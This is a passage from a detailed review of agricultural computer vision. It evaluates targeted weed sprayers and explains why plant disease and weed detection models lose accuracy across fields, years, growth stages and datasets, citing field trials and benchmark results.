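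Neither result was a hard test of the detection software. The corn plots also received other herbicides from a second tank, broadcast over the whole area, and these alone controlled 93% of the Palmer amaranth. Giant foxtail, a grass, was a stricter test because the broadcast herbicides alone controlled only 77% of it. Adding targeted spraying raised control to 94%, and adding a second broadcast raised it to 99%, but the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. In the soybean plots, weeds were so common that the See & Spray saved no more than 5% of the herbicide. It sprayed at least 95% of the ground, which is close to broadcast spraying regardless of what the software detected.

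Leise and colleagues also used the most sensitive detection setting, according to the paper on the Arkansas trial. Sprayers101's *Greeneye makes impressive debut* (2023) reports that Greeneye commissioned an evaluation at the University of Nebraska, so the corn trial may not have been fully independent.

The lowest setting did worse in Pennsylvania. Temple's *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* describes trials that John Wallace of Penn State ran in commercial soybean fields in 2025, with a sprayer whose maker the article does not name. At the lowest sensitivity, the machine sprayed only about 10% of the area, and herbicide reached 83% of the weeds, compared with 97% in the broadcast strips. Few of the escaped weeds grew above the soybeans, but some produced seed. The 83% is well above the 53% for small pigweeds in the five-state study, but this doesn't show that newer software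 is better, because the Pennsylvania fields had other weeds, some up to 10 cm tall.

A rival machine, ONE SMART SPRAY, comes from a joint venture of the German companies Bosch and BASF. It looks for crop rows and sprays any green it detects between them, without identifying species. Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control*, tested the machine's three settings, Efficacy, Balanced and Savings, in Kansas and Illinois. In soybean in Kansas in 2023, weeds covered 1.8% of the area after broadcast spraying, 3.4% with Efficacy, 5.5% with Balanced and 4.4% with Savings. Only Balanced and Savings differed significantly from broadcast spraying.

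The cost of Efficacy never differed significantly from that of the other two settings, although it is the most sensitive and would be expected to use the most herbicide. Barnhart and colleagues recommend it. The differences in cost may be small partly because the machine switches to broadcast spraying when it cannot detect the ground between the rows, as happened in corn with a broad canopy. The threshold has no effect during broadcast spraying. BASF supported the study, and one of its employees ran the Illinois trials.

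Farmers and contractors who use current machines mostly report financial results. Sprayers101's *Green-on-Green in Ontario* describes how Todd Frey, a contractor, sprayed his own 125-acre corn field with a See & Spray Premium in 2025. At medium sensitivity, the machine sprayed 25.8% of the field. Even with Deere's fee of 6 Canadian dollars per unsprayed acre, the job cost 631 dollars less than broadcast spraying would have. Nobody counted the weeds the machine missed, so the spraying may have worked, or 2025 may have been the first year of a problem like the one in Arkansas.

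### Plants that no threshold can separate

A threshold can only separate plants by their scores, and some scores don't distinguish weeds from crops. In the worked example of canola and wild mustard, the model gave the seedlings of both species the same 0.03% share for mustard. To hit the mustard seedling, a sprayer would need a threshold below 0.03%, and it would then also spray every canola plant in the table, including the adult. If weeds and crop plants have the same distribution of scores, any threshold that sprays 90% of the weeds also sprays 90% of the crop. Lowering the threshold further sprays more of both, until the machine is spraying the whole field.

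A high hit rate does not prove that a model works, because a sprayer that treats nearly all the ground will hit nearly all the weeds. The five-state study reports a 91.1% hit rate for small pigweeds but not how much clean ground each setting sprayed. The Arkansas trial gives better evidence. At the highest sensitivity, the sprayer skipped about half of the area and still left almost as few Palmer amaranth plants as broadcast spraying. If it had chosen half of the ground at random, it would have missed about half of the weeds on each pass, so its scores must have carried real information about where most of the weeds were.

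They may also have produced many false alarms. At the second spraying, the plots with the highest sensitivity had about one newly emerged weed per 10 square metres, plus any that had survived the first pass, and the machine sprayed 49.3% of the ground. Either the sprayer opened nozzles over several square metres for each weed, or it treated much weed-free ground. The trial does not separate these causes.

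Where the scores fail, a farmer can still change what the machine does. Barnhart and colleagues tried a "spike" programme, in which the machine broadcast a basic dose of herbicide everywhere and added more where it detected weeds, so even undetected weeds received the basic dose. In corn in Kansas in 2023, this left weeds on 7.3% of the area, compared with 15.1% when the machine sprayed only the weeds it detected. But in the Illinois corn trial, the herbicides for the spike programme cost $161 per hectare, compared with $90 for targeted spraying alone.

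The basic dose works because the crop tolerates a herbicide that kills the weeds, so the camera no longer has to tell every weed from the crop. This doesn't help in a replanted cornfield, where the corn left from the first sowing may tolerate the same herbicides as the new crop.

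## How much growth stage, season and damage each lower accuracy

The explanations disagree on whether biology or photography does the harm. If models learn traces of the photo session, new light or a new camera should hurt them more than a new variety does. If the training images leave out too many kinds of plants, or if the categories blur in young and mildly diseased ones, accuracy should fall even when the camera and the light stay the same. The drop from laboratory to field fits all of these accounts, because the plants and the photography change together. Mohanty and colleagues, for example, filled only two of the four cells in this table:

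| | Photographed the PlantVillage way | Photographed in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from the research stations | 99% | ? |
| Plants from elsewhere | ? | 31% |

If the bottom left cell were 95%, nearly all of the accuracy loss would come from photography, whereas at 35% it would come from the plants. The two causes could also interact, so that each lowers accuracy only a little by itself but both together lower it a lot.

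In *AgriPath*, networks trained only on laboratory images fell from an F1 score above 96% on laboratory images to below 7% on field images. Networks trained only on field images scored up to 78.8% on field images and about 13% on laboratory images. Laboratory images should be easier because their backgrounds are plain, so the second drop shows that difficulty alone does not explain the results. But the plants and the photography changed together in both tests, and often the diseases did too, so testing in both directions does not separate their effects.

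In the cassava trials, milder symptoms and a different phone each lowered accuracy on their own. Recall fell on mild symptoms even with one phone and controlled light, and Nuru's score on identical photographs depended on the phone.

### Cowpea at two sites and in two years

*Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues, 2026), a plant-breeding study, separates more of the factors. The team trained a model to find the flowers and pods of cowpea, a legume, because both are closely tied to yield. They photographed field plots in 2022 and 2023 at two California sites nearly 300 km apart, Davis and the Kearney research station. The same rover carried the cameras 1.5 metres above the ground throughout. The team used only images from June to August, so that the plants were at similar growth stages, and marked 6,926 flowers in 992 images and 4,998 pods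 in 596.

They then trained the same network repeatedly, each time holding back some varieties, one year, one site or a combination. The scores are mAP at a required overlap of 50%:

| What was new in the test | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| Varieties | 74.6% | 64.0% |
| Year (trained on 2022, tested on 2023) | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| Year (trained on 2023, tested on 2022) | 64.5% | 50.2% |
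| Site (trained at Davis, tested at Kearney) | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| Site (trained at Kearney, tested at Davis) | 67.3% | 48.2% |
| Year and varieties | 58.6% and 63.1% | 48.4% and 45.9% |
| Site and varieties | 50.6% and 60.8% | 53.8% and 45.0% |

New varieties lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But all the varieties were bred from the same set of parents, so the new ones were close relatives of those in the training set. A variety from another breeding programme might lower accuracy more.

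Accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points for flowers and 14 to 15 for pods when models were tested on a new year. The flower figures are less certain because the 64.5% has a margin of error of almost 10 points in either direction. The loss at a new site depended on where the model was trained. For flowers, a model trained at Davis lost 24.6 points at Kearney, but one trained at Kearney lost only 9.0 at Davis. For pods, the model trained at Kearney lost more, though the difference was smaller. Holding back a year or a site also leaves fewer images to train on, which may account for part of these losses.

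The rover and its cameras stayed the same, so a change of camera can't explain these losses. Kamangir and colleagues point to light, soil, plant density and structure, and field layout. They also measured how far the test images differed from the training images, both in image properties (brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise) and in content, as represented by a general-purpose vision model. Across the nine tests with something new, the loss on flowers correlates at about 0.8 with the difference in image properties and 0.15 with the difference in content, where 1 would be a perfect match. For pods the figures are about 0.2 and 0.6, so photography seems to explain the loss on flowers better than the loss on pods. But nine overlapping tests are few, and a denser canopy also changes a picture's brightness and contrast, so these measures do not cleanly separate photography from biology.

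### Simulated plants and a simulated camera

Kamangir and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the training set with computer-generated images of cowpea. They made 1,000 images for each task using Helios, a program that builds plants in three dimensions and calculates how light travels from them to a camera. Because the program places every flower and pod, no one has to label them by hand.

Such images are too clean, with uniform exposure and no sensor noise or compression. The team therefore added camera effects afterwards, such as noise, sharpening, colour shifts and JPEG compression, and used a search to find the strengths that made the images most like real ones. They measured similarity with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one set must move to match those in the other. If three simulated images have brightness 10, 20 and 30 and three real ones have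 12, 25 and 38, the moves are 2, 5 and 8, and the distance is their average, 5.

They also saved every scene both as an ordinary 8-bit image and as one that kept the full range of light, so that they could change the exposure later without losing detail. With no real photographs in training, the model scored 2.6% on flowers at Kearney when it learned from 8-bit images without camera effects, and 22.8% when it learned from full-range images with tuned effects. The simulated plants were the same, so the 20-point gain came from the simulated camera alone. Photography can therefore matter a great deal, but this comparison starts from pictures that no real camera would take, and switching from one phone to another may matter much less.

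Adding a few real photographs from the new site helped further. With one photograph, the score for pods was 35.4%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on that photograph without simulated images. For flowers, one photograph did about as well without the simulated images as with them. With five photographs, the flower score reached 51.8%, and with ten, 56.4%.

Kamangir and colleagues conclude that training on simulated images and as few as five real ones can match the real-data baseline. That baseline is 51.7%, the score of the model trained at Davis without any photographs from Kearney, rather than the 76.3% for familiar conditions. They did not test the Davis photographs together with five from Kearney, which a breeder who already had the Davis set would probably try first. The method worked less well for a new year. With ten real photographs from 2022, the best scores were 60.5% for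 flowers and 35.2% for pods, below the 64.5% and 50.2% of the models trained on real images from 2023.

### A new year in the same barley fields

The cowpea study compared different years but did not show how much of the accuracy loss came from changes in light. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for light more closely in *BAWSeg*. They flew a drone over two barley fields in Western Australia each year from 2020 to 2023, always at 120 metres and around midday. Before and after each flight, they photographed a panel of known reflectance and used it to correct every image for the strength of the sunlight.

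The model labels each pixel as barley, ryegrass (the weed) or other. Its score, called intersection over union, is the area that both the model and the human annotators mark as weed, divided by the area that either marks as weed.

| Test | Barley | Weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fields and years | 84.7% | 63.5% |
| Trained on one field, tested on the other | 84.0% and 84.6% | 57.6% and 58.4% |
| Trained on 2020 to 2022, tested on 2023 | 83.2% | 54.4% |

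Leaving 2023 out of training lowered the scores for that year by 9.1 points for weeds and 1.5 for barley. When the training set included other parts of the same fields from 2023, the weed scores for that year were 63.2% and 63.8%, as good as in any other year, so 2023 was not unusually difficult. The drop therefore came from testing on a year missing from the training set, although that set was also smaller by one year's images.

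Wang and colleagues argue that the weeds themselves had changed in shape, density and how they mixed with the crop. They reason that a failed light correction should have lowered accuracy on barley too. This is fairly good evidence that the weeds changed, but the weed score is also more sensitive to small errors. Each pixel covers about 6 centimetres of ground, so a small weed patch may be only a few pixels across, and a one-pixel error along its edge lowers accuracy far more than the same error along the edge of a barley field. A slight change in light could therefore also lower the weed score before it affected the barley score. The evidence also comes from only one new year, 2023.

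In barley, a new field lowered accuracy less than a new year did, whereas for cowpea flowers a new site lowered it most. Distance may explain the difference, since the barley fields lie less than 2 km apart and share their weather. Many tests change the field and the year at once. In *WeedsGalore* (2025), for example, a model for maize and weeds averaged 52.55% on the same kind of score in a second field. The drone was the same, but the field, the year and the amount of plant cover all differed, so it is hard to tell how much each one affected the score.

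### Seedlings and mature weeds

Growth stage raises two questions: whether young plants are harder to identify even for a model that has trained on them, and how much accuracy drops when the model hasn't trained on them.

For *WeedVision*, Islam, Sarker and colleagues (2025) grew 16 weed species in a greenhouse, recorded them every week for 11 weeks with one model of phone, and trained two networks to identify both the species and the week. Both networks were more accurate at later growth stages. Because the phone model stayed the same and the lighting was controlled, the plants' age is the most likely cause, although seedlings also have small bounding boxes, which are harder to match.

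The better network's mAP of 90.4% is less informative about performance on a farm. All 203,567 images show plants from 32 pots, an average of more than 6,000 per pot. Unless the team kept whole pots out of the training set, most test images were near-copies of training images. Naming the exact week is also harder than naming the species. In cotton fields, the best model in *Multi-growth stage plant recognition* reached a strict mAP of only 47.34% for eight stages of a single weed, and grouping similar stages improved the result.

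Shen and colleagues tested their model, WeedNet, on 612 web photographs of 84 weeds that matter in Iowa. It named 79.2% correctly. They also tested it on CWD30, a collection that follows crops and weeds through their development, before and after fine-tuning it on images from that collection:

| Stage | Web photographs | CWD30, before fine-tuning | CWD30, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.8% | 34.1% | 88.8% |
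| Middle | 80.2% | 54.1% | 94.3% |
| Late | 85.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |

In the web photographs, accuracy was 65.8% for plants with at most three true leaves, 20 points lower than for flowering or fruiting ones. The seedling figure comes from only 151 photographs and could be off by 7 or 8 points, which is too little to explain the gap. However, the photographs came from many government and university websites, so those of seedlings may also differ in distance, background or sharpness. Resemblance between species lowered accuracy even more than early growth stage did. On a separate set of look-alikes at various stages, WeedNet scored 60.6%, with 50.0% for pigweeds and their relatives and 45.2% for grasses.

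The CWD30 results suggest that much of the difficulty with seedlings can be overcome. After fine-tuning, the model did slightly better on early plants than on late ones, so the seedling images must have contained enough information to tell most of these species apart. This supports the coverage view over the idea that seedlings in general lack visible differences, though particular pairs may still lack them, such as wild mustard and canola before their true leaves appear.

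Fine-tuning also adapted WeedNet to the way the CWD30 images were photographed, and its gain on late-stage plants gives a rough measure of this effect. WeedNet had already trained on many mature plants, but fine-tuning still raised its score on them by 35 points. If most of that rise came from adapting to the photography, a similar number of the 55 points gained on seedlings probably did too, which leaves about 20 points for growth stage. This estimate is crude because scores that start lower have more room to rise.

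Answering the second question requires testing a model on a growth stage it was not trained on. *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection* (2018) describes such a test in a German sugar beet field. The researchers trained on about 1,500 images of beets with two leaves, when each plant covered about one square centimetre. They tested on another part of the same field about ten days later, when the beets were six times as large. A network that classified each image by appearance alone lost accuracy. A second network, which took in several successive images and could use the regular spacing of the sown beets, kept an F1 score of 91%. Since the field and season were the same, the ten days of growth probably caused most of the first network's loss.

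Satellite maps show a more extreme case. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) compares maps of the same places in the same year, made from images taken either in or outside the local growing season. Outside it, the F1 scores for crops kept only 12 to 19% of their in-season value, while those for other types of land cover kept 66 to 93%. At one site, the model assigned 39% of the area to the class "other", up from less than 1% in season. Almost none of those assignments were correct, yet the model's average confidence in them was 77%, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the confidence scores. Such a model tells crops apart by how they develop over the season, and out of season there may be no crop to see. The loss is therefore an upper limit on the effect of a difference in growth stage.

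Late growth stages can also lower accuracy by crowding the image, even when the weeds themselves are no harder to recognise. In 2024, Shen and colleagues ran WeedNet on drone and rover images taken in Iowa fields between mid-August and mid-September. When they cropped the image to a single weed, accuracy stayed stable as the season went on. When they left the surroundings in, accuracy declined from late August because leaves overlapped and several species filled the frame, making it unclear which plant the model should name.

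### A soybean sensor with a short season

An extreme case is a sensor that cannot tell plant species apart. *Smart Soybean Production in Brazil* (Kool, de Jonge and Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) describes four years of trials with WEED-IT, which detects green plants by the faint fluorescence of their chlorophyll. Because it cannot identify species, the Wageningen researchers tried to infer which plants were weeds from the pattern of the crop. Brazilian farmers usually drive their sprayers at an angle of 30 to 45 degrees to the rows, so the rows pass under the sensor at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which finds regular rhythms in a signal, can then predict where the next row will be, and any plant between the predicted rows counts as a weed.

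The method works only for part of the season. In 2022, the sensor detected the soybeans poorly just after they emerged, so there were no clear rows to predict from. Later, the leaves of neighbouring rows covered the ground between them, and the sensor could no longer find weeds there. Kool and colleagues recommend starting at least two weeks after planting and stopping when the canopy closes.

A formula in their report shows how the window shrinks. The share of the ground that the sensor measures without any crop in view is

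D = 1 − (beam width × cos(angle)) / gap between the rows' leaves

Their figures imply a beam about 12.5 cm wide and rows 45 cm apart. At an angle of 30 degrees, D is 76% while the plants are tiny, falls to 46% when the leaves have narrowed the gap between rows to 20 cm, and reaches zero at 11 cm. The sensor therefore loses its last clear view of the soil before the canopy fully closes.

These limits don't carry over directly to cameras, which can use the shape of a leaf. But a photograph from above can't show a weed covered by the crop, so better training images would not help there either. The trials also give no rate of correct detections. In 2021 the team lost much of its reference data on where the weeds were, and in 2024 its annotation of the weeds was too imprecise to use.

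### Damaged plants

In the same trials, animals ate so much of the soybean plot in 2021 that little crop remained to detect, and in other years weather and wildlife left the stand uneven. Kool and colleagues report that this made it harder to find a clear rhythm in the signal. Gaps in a row weaken the pattern, and a crop plant that stands out of line looks like a weed. The sugar beet network that relied on regular spacing might have the same weakness. Using the planting pattern can thus help a model handle changes in growth stage, but it can also make the model more sensitive to damage that a leaf-by-leaf classifier might tolerate.

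This is damage to the stand of plants, which is a different problem from damage to individual leaves. Nuru's results for green mites do not show how much leaf damage lowers accuracy, because the app has a label for mite damage and was trained on examples of it. A proper test would use injuries the model has no label for, such as hail tears on an otherwise healthy leaf, and count how often the model reports a disease.

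A second disease on a leaf can nearly halve the share of probability a model gives to the first. Suppose a model with 38 labels gives a diseased leaf a score of 6 for its disease and 0 for everything else, which makes the disease's share about 92%. If the leaf has a second disease that also scores 6, each gets about 48%. An app that shows only diagnoses above 85% would report the single infection but show nothing for the leaf with two. A model that gives each disease its own yes-or-no score would avoid this problem, as long as one disease does not hide the symptoms of the other.

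The table below lists each loss in accuracy alongside everything else that changed. The scores use different metrics, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Factor | Study | Size of loss | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New varieties | Kamangir and colleagues, cowpea | 1.7 points for flowers, 1.1 for pods | Little, but the varieties were related |
| New year, same sites | Kamangir and colleagues, cowpea | 10.6 to 11.8 points for flowers, 13.5 to 14.9 for pods | Light, canopy, fewer training images |
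| New year, same fields | Wang and colleagues, barley | 9.1 points for weeds, 1.5 for barley | Weed density, visible soil, one year less of training |
| New site, 300 km away | Kamangir and colleagues, cowpea | 9.0 to 24.6 points for flowers, 13.8 to 16.9 for pods | Light, soil, field layout, fewer training images |
| New field, under 2 km away | Wang and colleagues, barley | 5.1 to 5.9 points for weeds | Weed density, fewer training images |
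| Seedlings instead of flowering plants | Shen and colleagues, 84 weeds | 19.9 points | Websites that supplied the photographs |
| Outside the growing season | *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* | 81 to 88% of the F1 score for crops | Whether a crop was standing at all |
| Damage by wildlife and weather | Kool and colleagues, soybean | Not measured | Site, year, sensor height, driving angle |

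The missing comparison would vary only the damage. Researchers would photograph plants of one variety and age in one field, on the same day and with the same camera. Some plants would be intact, and others would be chewed by insects, torn by hail, exposed to drifting herbicide, or infected with one disease or two.

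## Whether more data or larger models hold up in unseen fields

In 2016, Mohanty and colleagues expected more varied photographs to close the gap. The largest collection now holds 15 times as many images as PlantVillage, and some models have 100 times as many parameters as AlexNet. The explanations imply different effects of this growth in an unseen field.

Under the coverage view, accuracy should rise as the training data covers more fields, seasons and varieties, while extra photographs of familiar fields should add little. Under the shortcut view, those extra photographs should also add little, because they repeat the same cues. The shortcut view also implies that a model never trained on a collection should lose less accuracy outside the laboratory, because it can't have learned that collection's shortcuts.

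If some categories have no visible boundary, more data or larger models should help only up to a limit, and the remaining errors should be mostly mild cases and look-alikes. If the problem is the decision threshold, a model should still score the right plants higher than the others in a new field. Its mAP, which covers all thresholds, should hold up even where its F1 score falls.

### 220,000 leaves from Japanese farms

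One of the largest tests is Shibuya's study of four crops. Specialists infected the plants directly or with insects and grew them in isolation to prevent mixed infections, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the model's errors. The images show both early and typical symptoms. F1 scores fell from 98.2%–99.5% in the training fields to 45.3%–87.6% in other fields, though Nogami and colleagues, citing another paper on the study, give the low end as 49.6%.

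| Crop | Labels | Training images | Average number of fields per label | F1 in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 4 | 16,859 | 5.5 | 87.6% |
| Eggplant | 7 | 30,645 | 2.7 | 76.3% |
| Tomato | 10 | 38,648 | 3.2 | 65.2% |
| Cucumber | 10 | 82,845 | 2.7 | 45.3% |

Crops with more training images scored worse. Strawberry is an easier task because it has only four labels, but tomato and cucumber both have ten, and the cucumber model scored 20 points lower than the tomato model despite having twice as many training images. The F1 score slightly overstates the failure because it weights rare and common diseases equally. The cucumber model correctly classified 61.7% of leaves from other fields.

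The number of fields each label's images came from may explain part of the pattern. Images for every strawberry label came from five or six fields. All 24,209 training images of cucumber mosaic disease, the most for any label in the study, came from one field. Photographs from one field tend to look alike (*Hierarchical Object Detection and Recognition Framework for Practical Plant Disease Diagnosis*, 2024), so thousands more add little variety. However, four crops are too few to separate this effect from that of the number of labels.

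Nogami and colleagues later trained a newer network on a similar collection of 223,073 images from 23 fields. For the three crops in both studies, their training sets were 18 to 33% larger than Shibuya's. When no photographs from the test fields were used in training, F1 scores were 47.7% for cucumber, 61.5% for tomato and 75.5% for eggplant, all within 4 points of Shibuya's. The comparison is rough because the labels and test images differed somewhat, but it provides no evidence that the extra images or the newer network helped.

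Scores differed even more between diseases than between crops. With about 4,400 training images each, the F1 score was 95.4% for tomato powdery mildew and only 1.7% for cucumber bacterial spot. Powdery mildew leaves a conspicuous white coating, so visibility may explain some of this difference. But training on a few local photographs raised the score for bacterial spot to as much as 78.9%. Either the disease has visible signs that the model did not learn from the original training images, or the model learned new shortcuts from the local photographs.

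A test can be easy even when its photographs come from real fields. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) used a robot to photograph three tomato diseases in experimental fields. Each disease grew in its own plot, so a model tested on other photographs of the same plots could do well by recognising the plot. *CropCop* (2026), a model with 120 labels, has a similar weakness because image borders and metadata still predict the label in its collection, even after its developers dealt with duplicate images that had leaked into the test.

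### Weed detectors on seven collections

Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, tested how well weed detectors trained on one public image collection perform on others. They trained YOLO26, a small, fast detector, on each of seven collections, which cover settings such as maize, cotton, beans, gardens and fallow land. They merged all weed species into one label, "weed", and tested each model on all seven collections. Strict mean average precision (mAP) averaged 60.3% on a model's own collection and 14.8% on the other six.

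This is strong evidence against blaming the threshold alone, since choosing a better one for each new collection would not have raised the 14.8%.

The results for the 42 pairs of collections varied widely. The highest, 56.2%, came from training on a collection of five weed species and testing on one of Palmer amaranth. The next highest, 55.1%, came from training on a collection of 12 cotton weeds and testing on the same Palmer amaranth images. Both training collections include Palmer amaranth, so neither model was tested on a new species. Without these two pairs, the average is about 13%.

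Images also differ in how many plants they show, and probably in how large those plants appear. Annotators marked an average of 57 plants per image, crops included, in a collection of maize and beans photographed by a robot, compared with between one and three in four other collections. A model trained on pictures of one or two weeds may have seen few plants as small as those in the robot's images.

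Differences in labelling lower the scores in several ways, only some of which would matter to a farmer. A model trained on fallow land was never trained to ignore maize plants, and when it marks one as a weed, the test correctly counts a false alarm. But a model may also mark a real weed that the annotators left unlabelled because they were labelling only Palmer amaranth. The test would count that as a false alarm too, although a sprayer should treat the plant.

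Annotators also draw boxes differently. Suppose one team draws a tight box of 10 by 10 centimetres around a weed, and another leaves a margin of one centimetre on each side, which makes the box 12 by 12. Their overlap is the shared area divided by the total:

100 / 144 = 69%

Strict mAP uses ten overlap thresholds, and these two boxes meet only the lowest four, from 50% to 65%. A model that had learned the first team's way of drawing boxes would score 40% on a test labelled by the second team, even if it found every weed and raised no false alarms. Zdraveska and colleagues report only the strict score for transfers, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from loosely matching boxes and how much from missed weeds.

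They also trained one model on all seven collections. It averaged 62.3%, about two points more than the separate models, but the test images came from the same seven collections. Training on six and testing on the seventh would have shown whether variety helps in an unseen field.

On familiar collections, the largest version of YOLO26 the team tested averaged 66.3% mAP, only slightly above the smallest version's 64.1%, despite having more than eight times as many parameters. The team tested transfer with just one size, so the benchmark does not show whether a larger network would transfer better.

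### Three kinds of model on laboratory and field images

*AgriPath* compares types of model more directly. Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia combined 12 public collections into a dataset of 111,307 images with 65 labels for crop and disease, and marked whether each image was taken in the laboratory or the field. They trained seven models on a more balanced subset of 28,482 images.

Two of the models are convolutional networks, which scan an image for small local patterns and are the usual choice for plant disease. Two are contrastive vision-language models, which have learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. The team kept these lists fixed and trained only a new last layer. The other three are generative vision-language models, which pass the image's features to a language model that writes the answer in words. The table gives each model's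 F1 score on field images:

| Model | Kind | Trained on laboratory images | Trained on field images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 4.3% | 73.2% | 69.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | convolutional | 6.3% | 78.8% | 74.6% |
| SigLIP | contrastive | 13.5% | 75.6% | 72.9% |
| CLIP | contrastive | 11.0% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| SmolVLM, 500 million parameters | generative | 18.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
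| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | generative | 23.8% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | generative | 24.6% | 73.8% | 78.4% |

After training on laboratory images alone, the vision-language models kept more of their accuracy in the field than the convolutional networks did, probably partly because they had already been trained on a wide range of pictures. But even the best model's accuracy fell from 94.1% on laboratory images to 24.6% on field images, and more than doubling the size of Qwen2.5-VL added less than a percentage point. Part of the drop is unavoidable because some labels have only field images, so a model trained on laboratory images had no examples of them.

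When the training data included field images, the large models lost their advantage. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small network by current standards, beat a model with 7 billion parameters by 5 points. But ConvNeXt-Tiny scored its 78.8% on test images from the same collections as the training images, so the score doesn't measure performance in unseen fields. Shibuya's results suggest it would be lower there.

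Adding laboratory images to the field images lowered the field scores of the convolutional and contrastive models by 2.5 to 4.2 points but raised those of the generative models by 0.8 to 4.6 points. More data can therefore hurt performance when it is the wrong kind, as Nalwanga and colleagues also found when they pooled six collections. The extra labels may be one reason in both studies.

The team also compared labels that had similar numbers of laboratory and field images with labels that came mostly from the laboratory. They took one model of each kind, trained on both sorts of image:

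| F1 on field images | Convolutional | Contrastive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 balanced labels | 82.0% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| 8 labels mostly from the laboratory | 72.1% | 72.2% | 76.6% |

Scores were 6 to 10 points lower for diseases with few field images, whereas the three kinds of model differed by less than 5 points within each row. This supports the coverage view, but the two groups contain different diseases, which may not be equally hard to identify, and no label had more than 23 field images in the test.

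### Categories defined in words

Contrastive models can also classify images without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user describes each category in words, and the model turns both the description and the photograph into lists of numbers, t and v. It then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (v · t) / (length of v × length of t)

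Here v · t means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a photograph becomes (3, 4) and a description of late blight becomes (4, 3), their similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96. If the description of a healthy leaf becomes (4, −3), its similarity to the photograph is 0, so the model labels the photograph "late blight". Changing the wording of a description therefore moves the category boundary.

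Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, tried this on 945 photographs of potato leaves that were healthy or had early or late blight. The images came from a phone app called Farmy, two collections from Africa and Peru, and the internet. They wrote six descriptions of each condition and added up the descriptions' similarities to each photograph. For comparison, they trained seven ordinary classifiers on PlantVillage's 2,152 potato images. Four of these were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to the others.

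| Model | Training on potato leaves | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | PlantVillage | 30.2% to 33.7% |
| Four vision transformers | PlantVillage | 35.2% to 61.4% |
| CLIP, two versions | none | 56.6% and 66.3% |

The best score came from a model that had not been trained on PlantVillage's potato images, as the shortcut view predicts. But the best transformer was trained on the same images as the convolutional networks, including their shortcuts, and scored almost twice as high. A model's design therefore matters as well as its data. Size does not explain the scores, at least among the transformers. Two versions with 86 million parameters each scored 61.4% and 47.1%, and the better one cut the image into smaller patches.

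The best transformer may also have been better than its F1 score suggests. Benabbas and colleagues measured how well each model ranked leaves, regardless of threshold, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The transformer scored 0.87 to 0.89, and the better version of CLIP scored 0.80. Only 7% of the transformer's training images showed healthy leaves, compared with 28% of the test images, so correcting for this label shift might have raised its F1 score above CLIP's. The same correction could not have made the convolutional network ResNet50 accurate, because it ranked leaves about as well as guessing, at 0.48 to 0.56.

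Categories defined in words can miss mild cases, just as curated training photographs can. The descriptions list textbook symptoms, such as brown spots with yellow halos for early blight. In one example from Benabbas and colleagues, a leaf with early blight but no clear symptoms best matched the description "a vibrant, intact potato plant", and CLIP classified it as healthy.

The method also performs poorly when there are many categories. In *AgriPath*, a larger version of CLIP scored 14.3% on 65 labels without further training, and SigLIP scored 0.2%, compared with 1.9% for random guessing.

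### General-purpose models in 2026

Generative models such as Gemini and GPT don't need a list of categories, because a user can ask what is wrong with a plant. Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues (2025) found in *AgroBench* that most openly available models were close to guessing when identifying weeds. Newer generative models do better, but still fall well short of models trained for the task.

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, which they have since updated with newer models. They tested eight models on images from 220 collections with 1,832 labels. In open-ended answers, the best model correctly named the condition or species 35.6% of the time. The best multiple-choice score was 54.9%. A small network trained on ten images per label reached 77.3%.

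That comparison favors the small network. It trained on images from the same collections as the test images, so it could use shortcuts specific to those collections, and it chose only among the labels of each image's own collection. The 77.3% therefore does not show that the small network would perform better in an unseen field.

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues also removed the correct answer from some multiple-choice questions and offered "None of the above". When the other options were plausible, the models still picked one in 32 to 60% of cases. They rarely answered "I don't know", so a farmer whose crop has an unlisted disease could easily get a wrong diagnosis.

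Tests of closed models are narrower. *BananaVLM* (2026) tested five versions of Gemini on banana diseases, using images like those in its own training set and images from elsewhere. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) asked models a series of questions about each diseased plant and found that they described spots and dead leaf edges well but struggled to diagnose the disease from them.

| Test | Best general-purpose model | Score | Trained model |
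|---|---|---|---|
| Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, free answer | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 35.6% | 77.3% |
| Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, multiple choice | Gemma-4-31B | 54.9% | 77.3% |
| *BananaVLM*, familiar kind of image | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 92.2% |
| *BananaVLM*, images from elsewhere | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23.9% | 83.3% |
| *Thinking Like a Botanist*, disease identification | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.444 out of 1 | not tested |

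The banana model was trained on only about 800 labelled images and lost 9 points on images from elsewhere, far less than the cucumber model lost in Shibuya's study.

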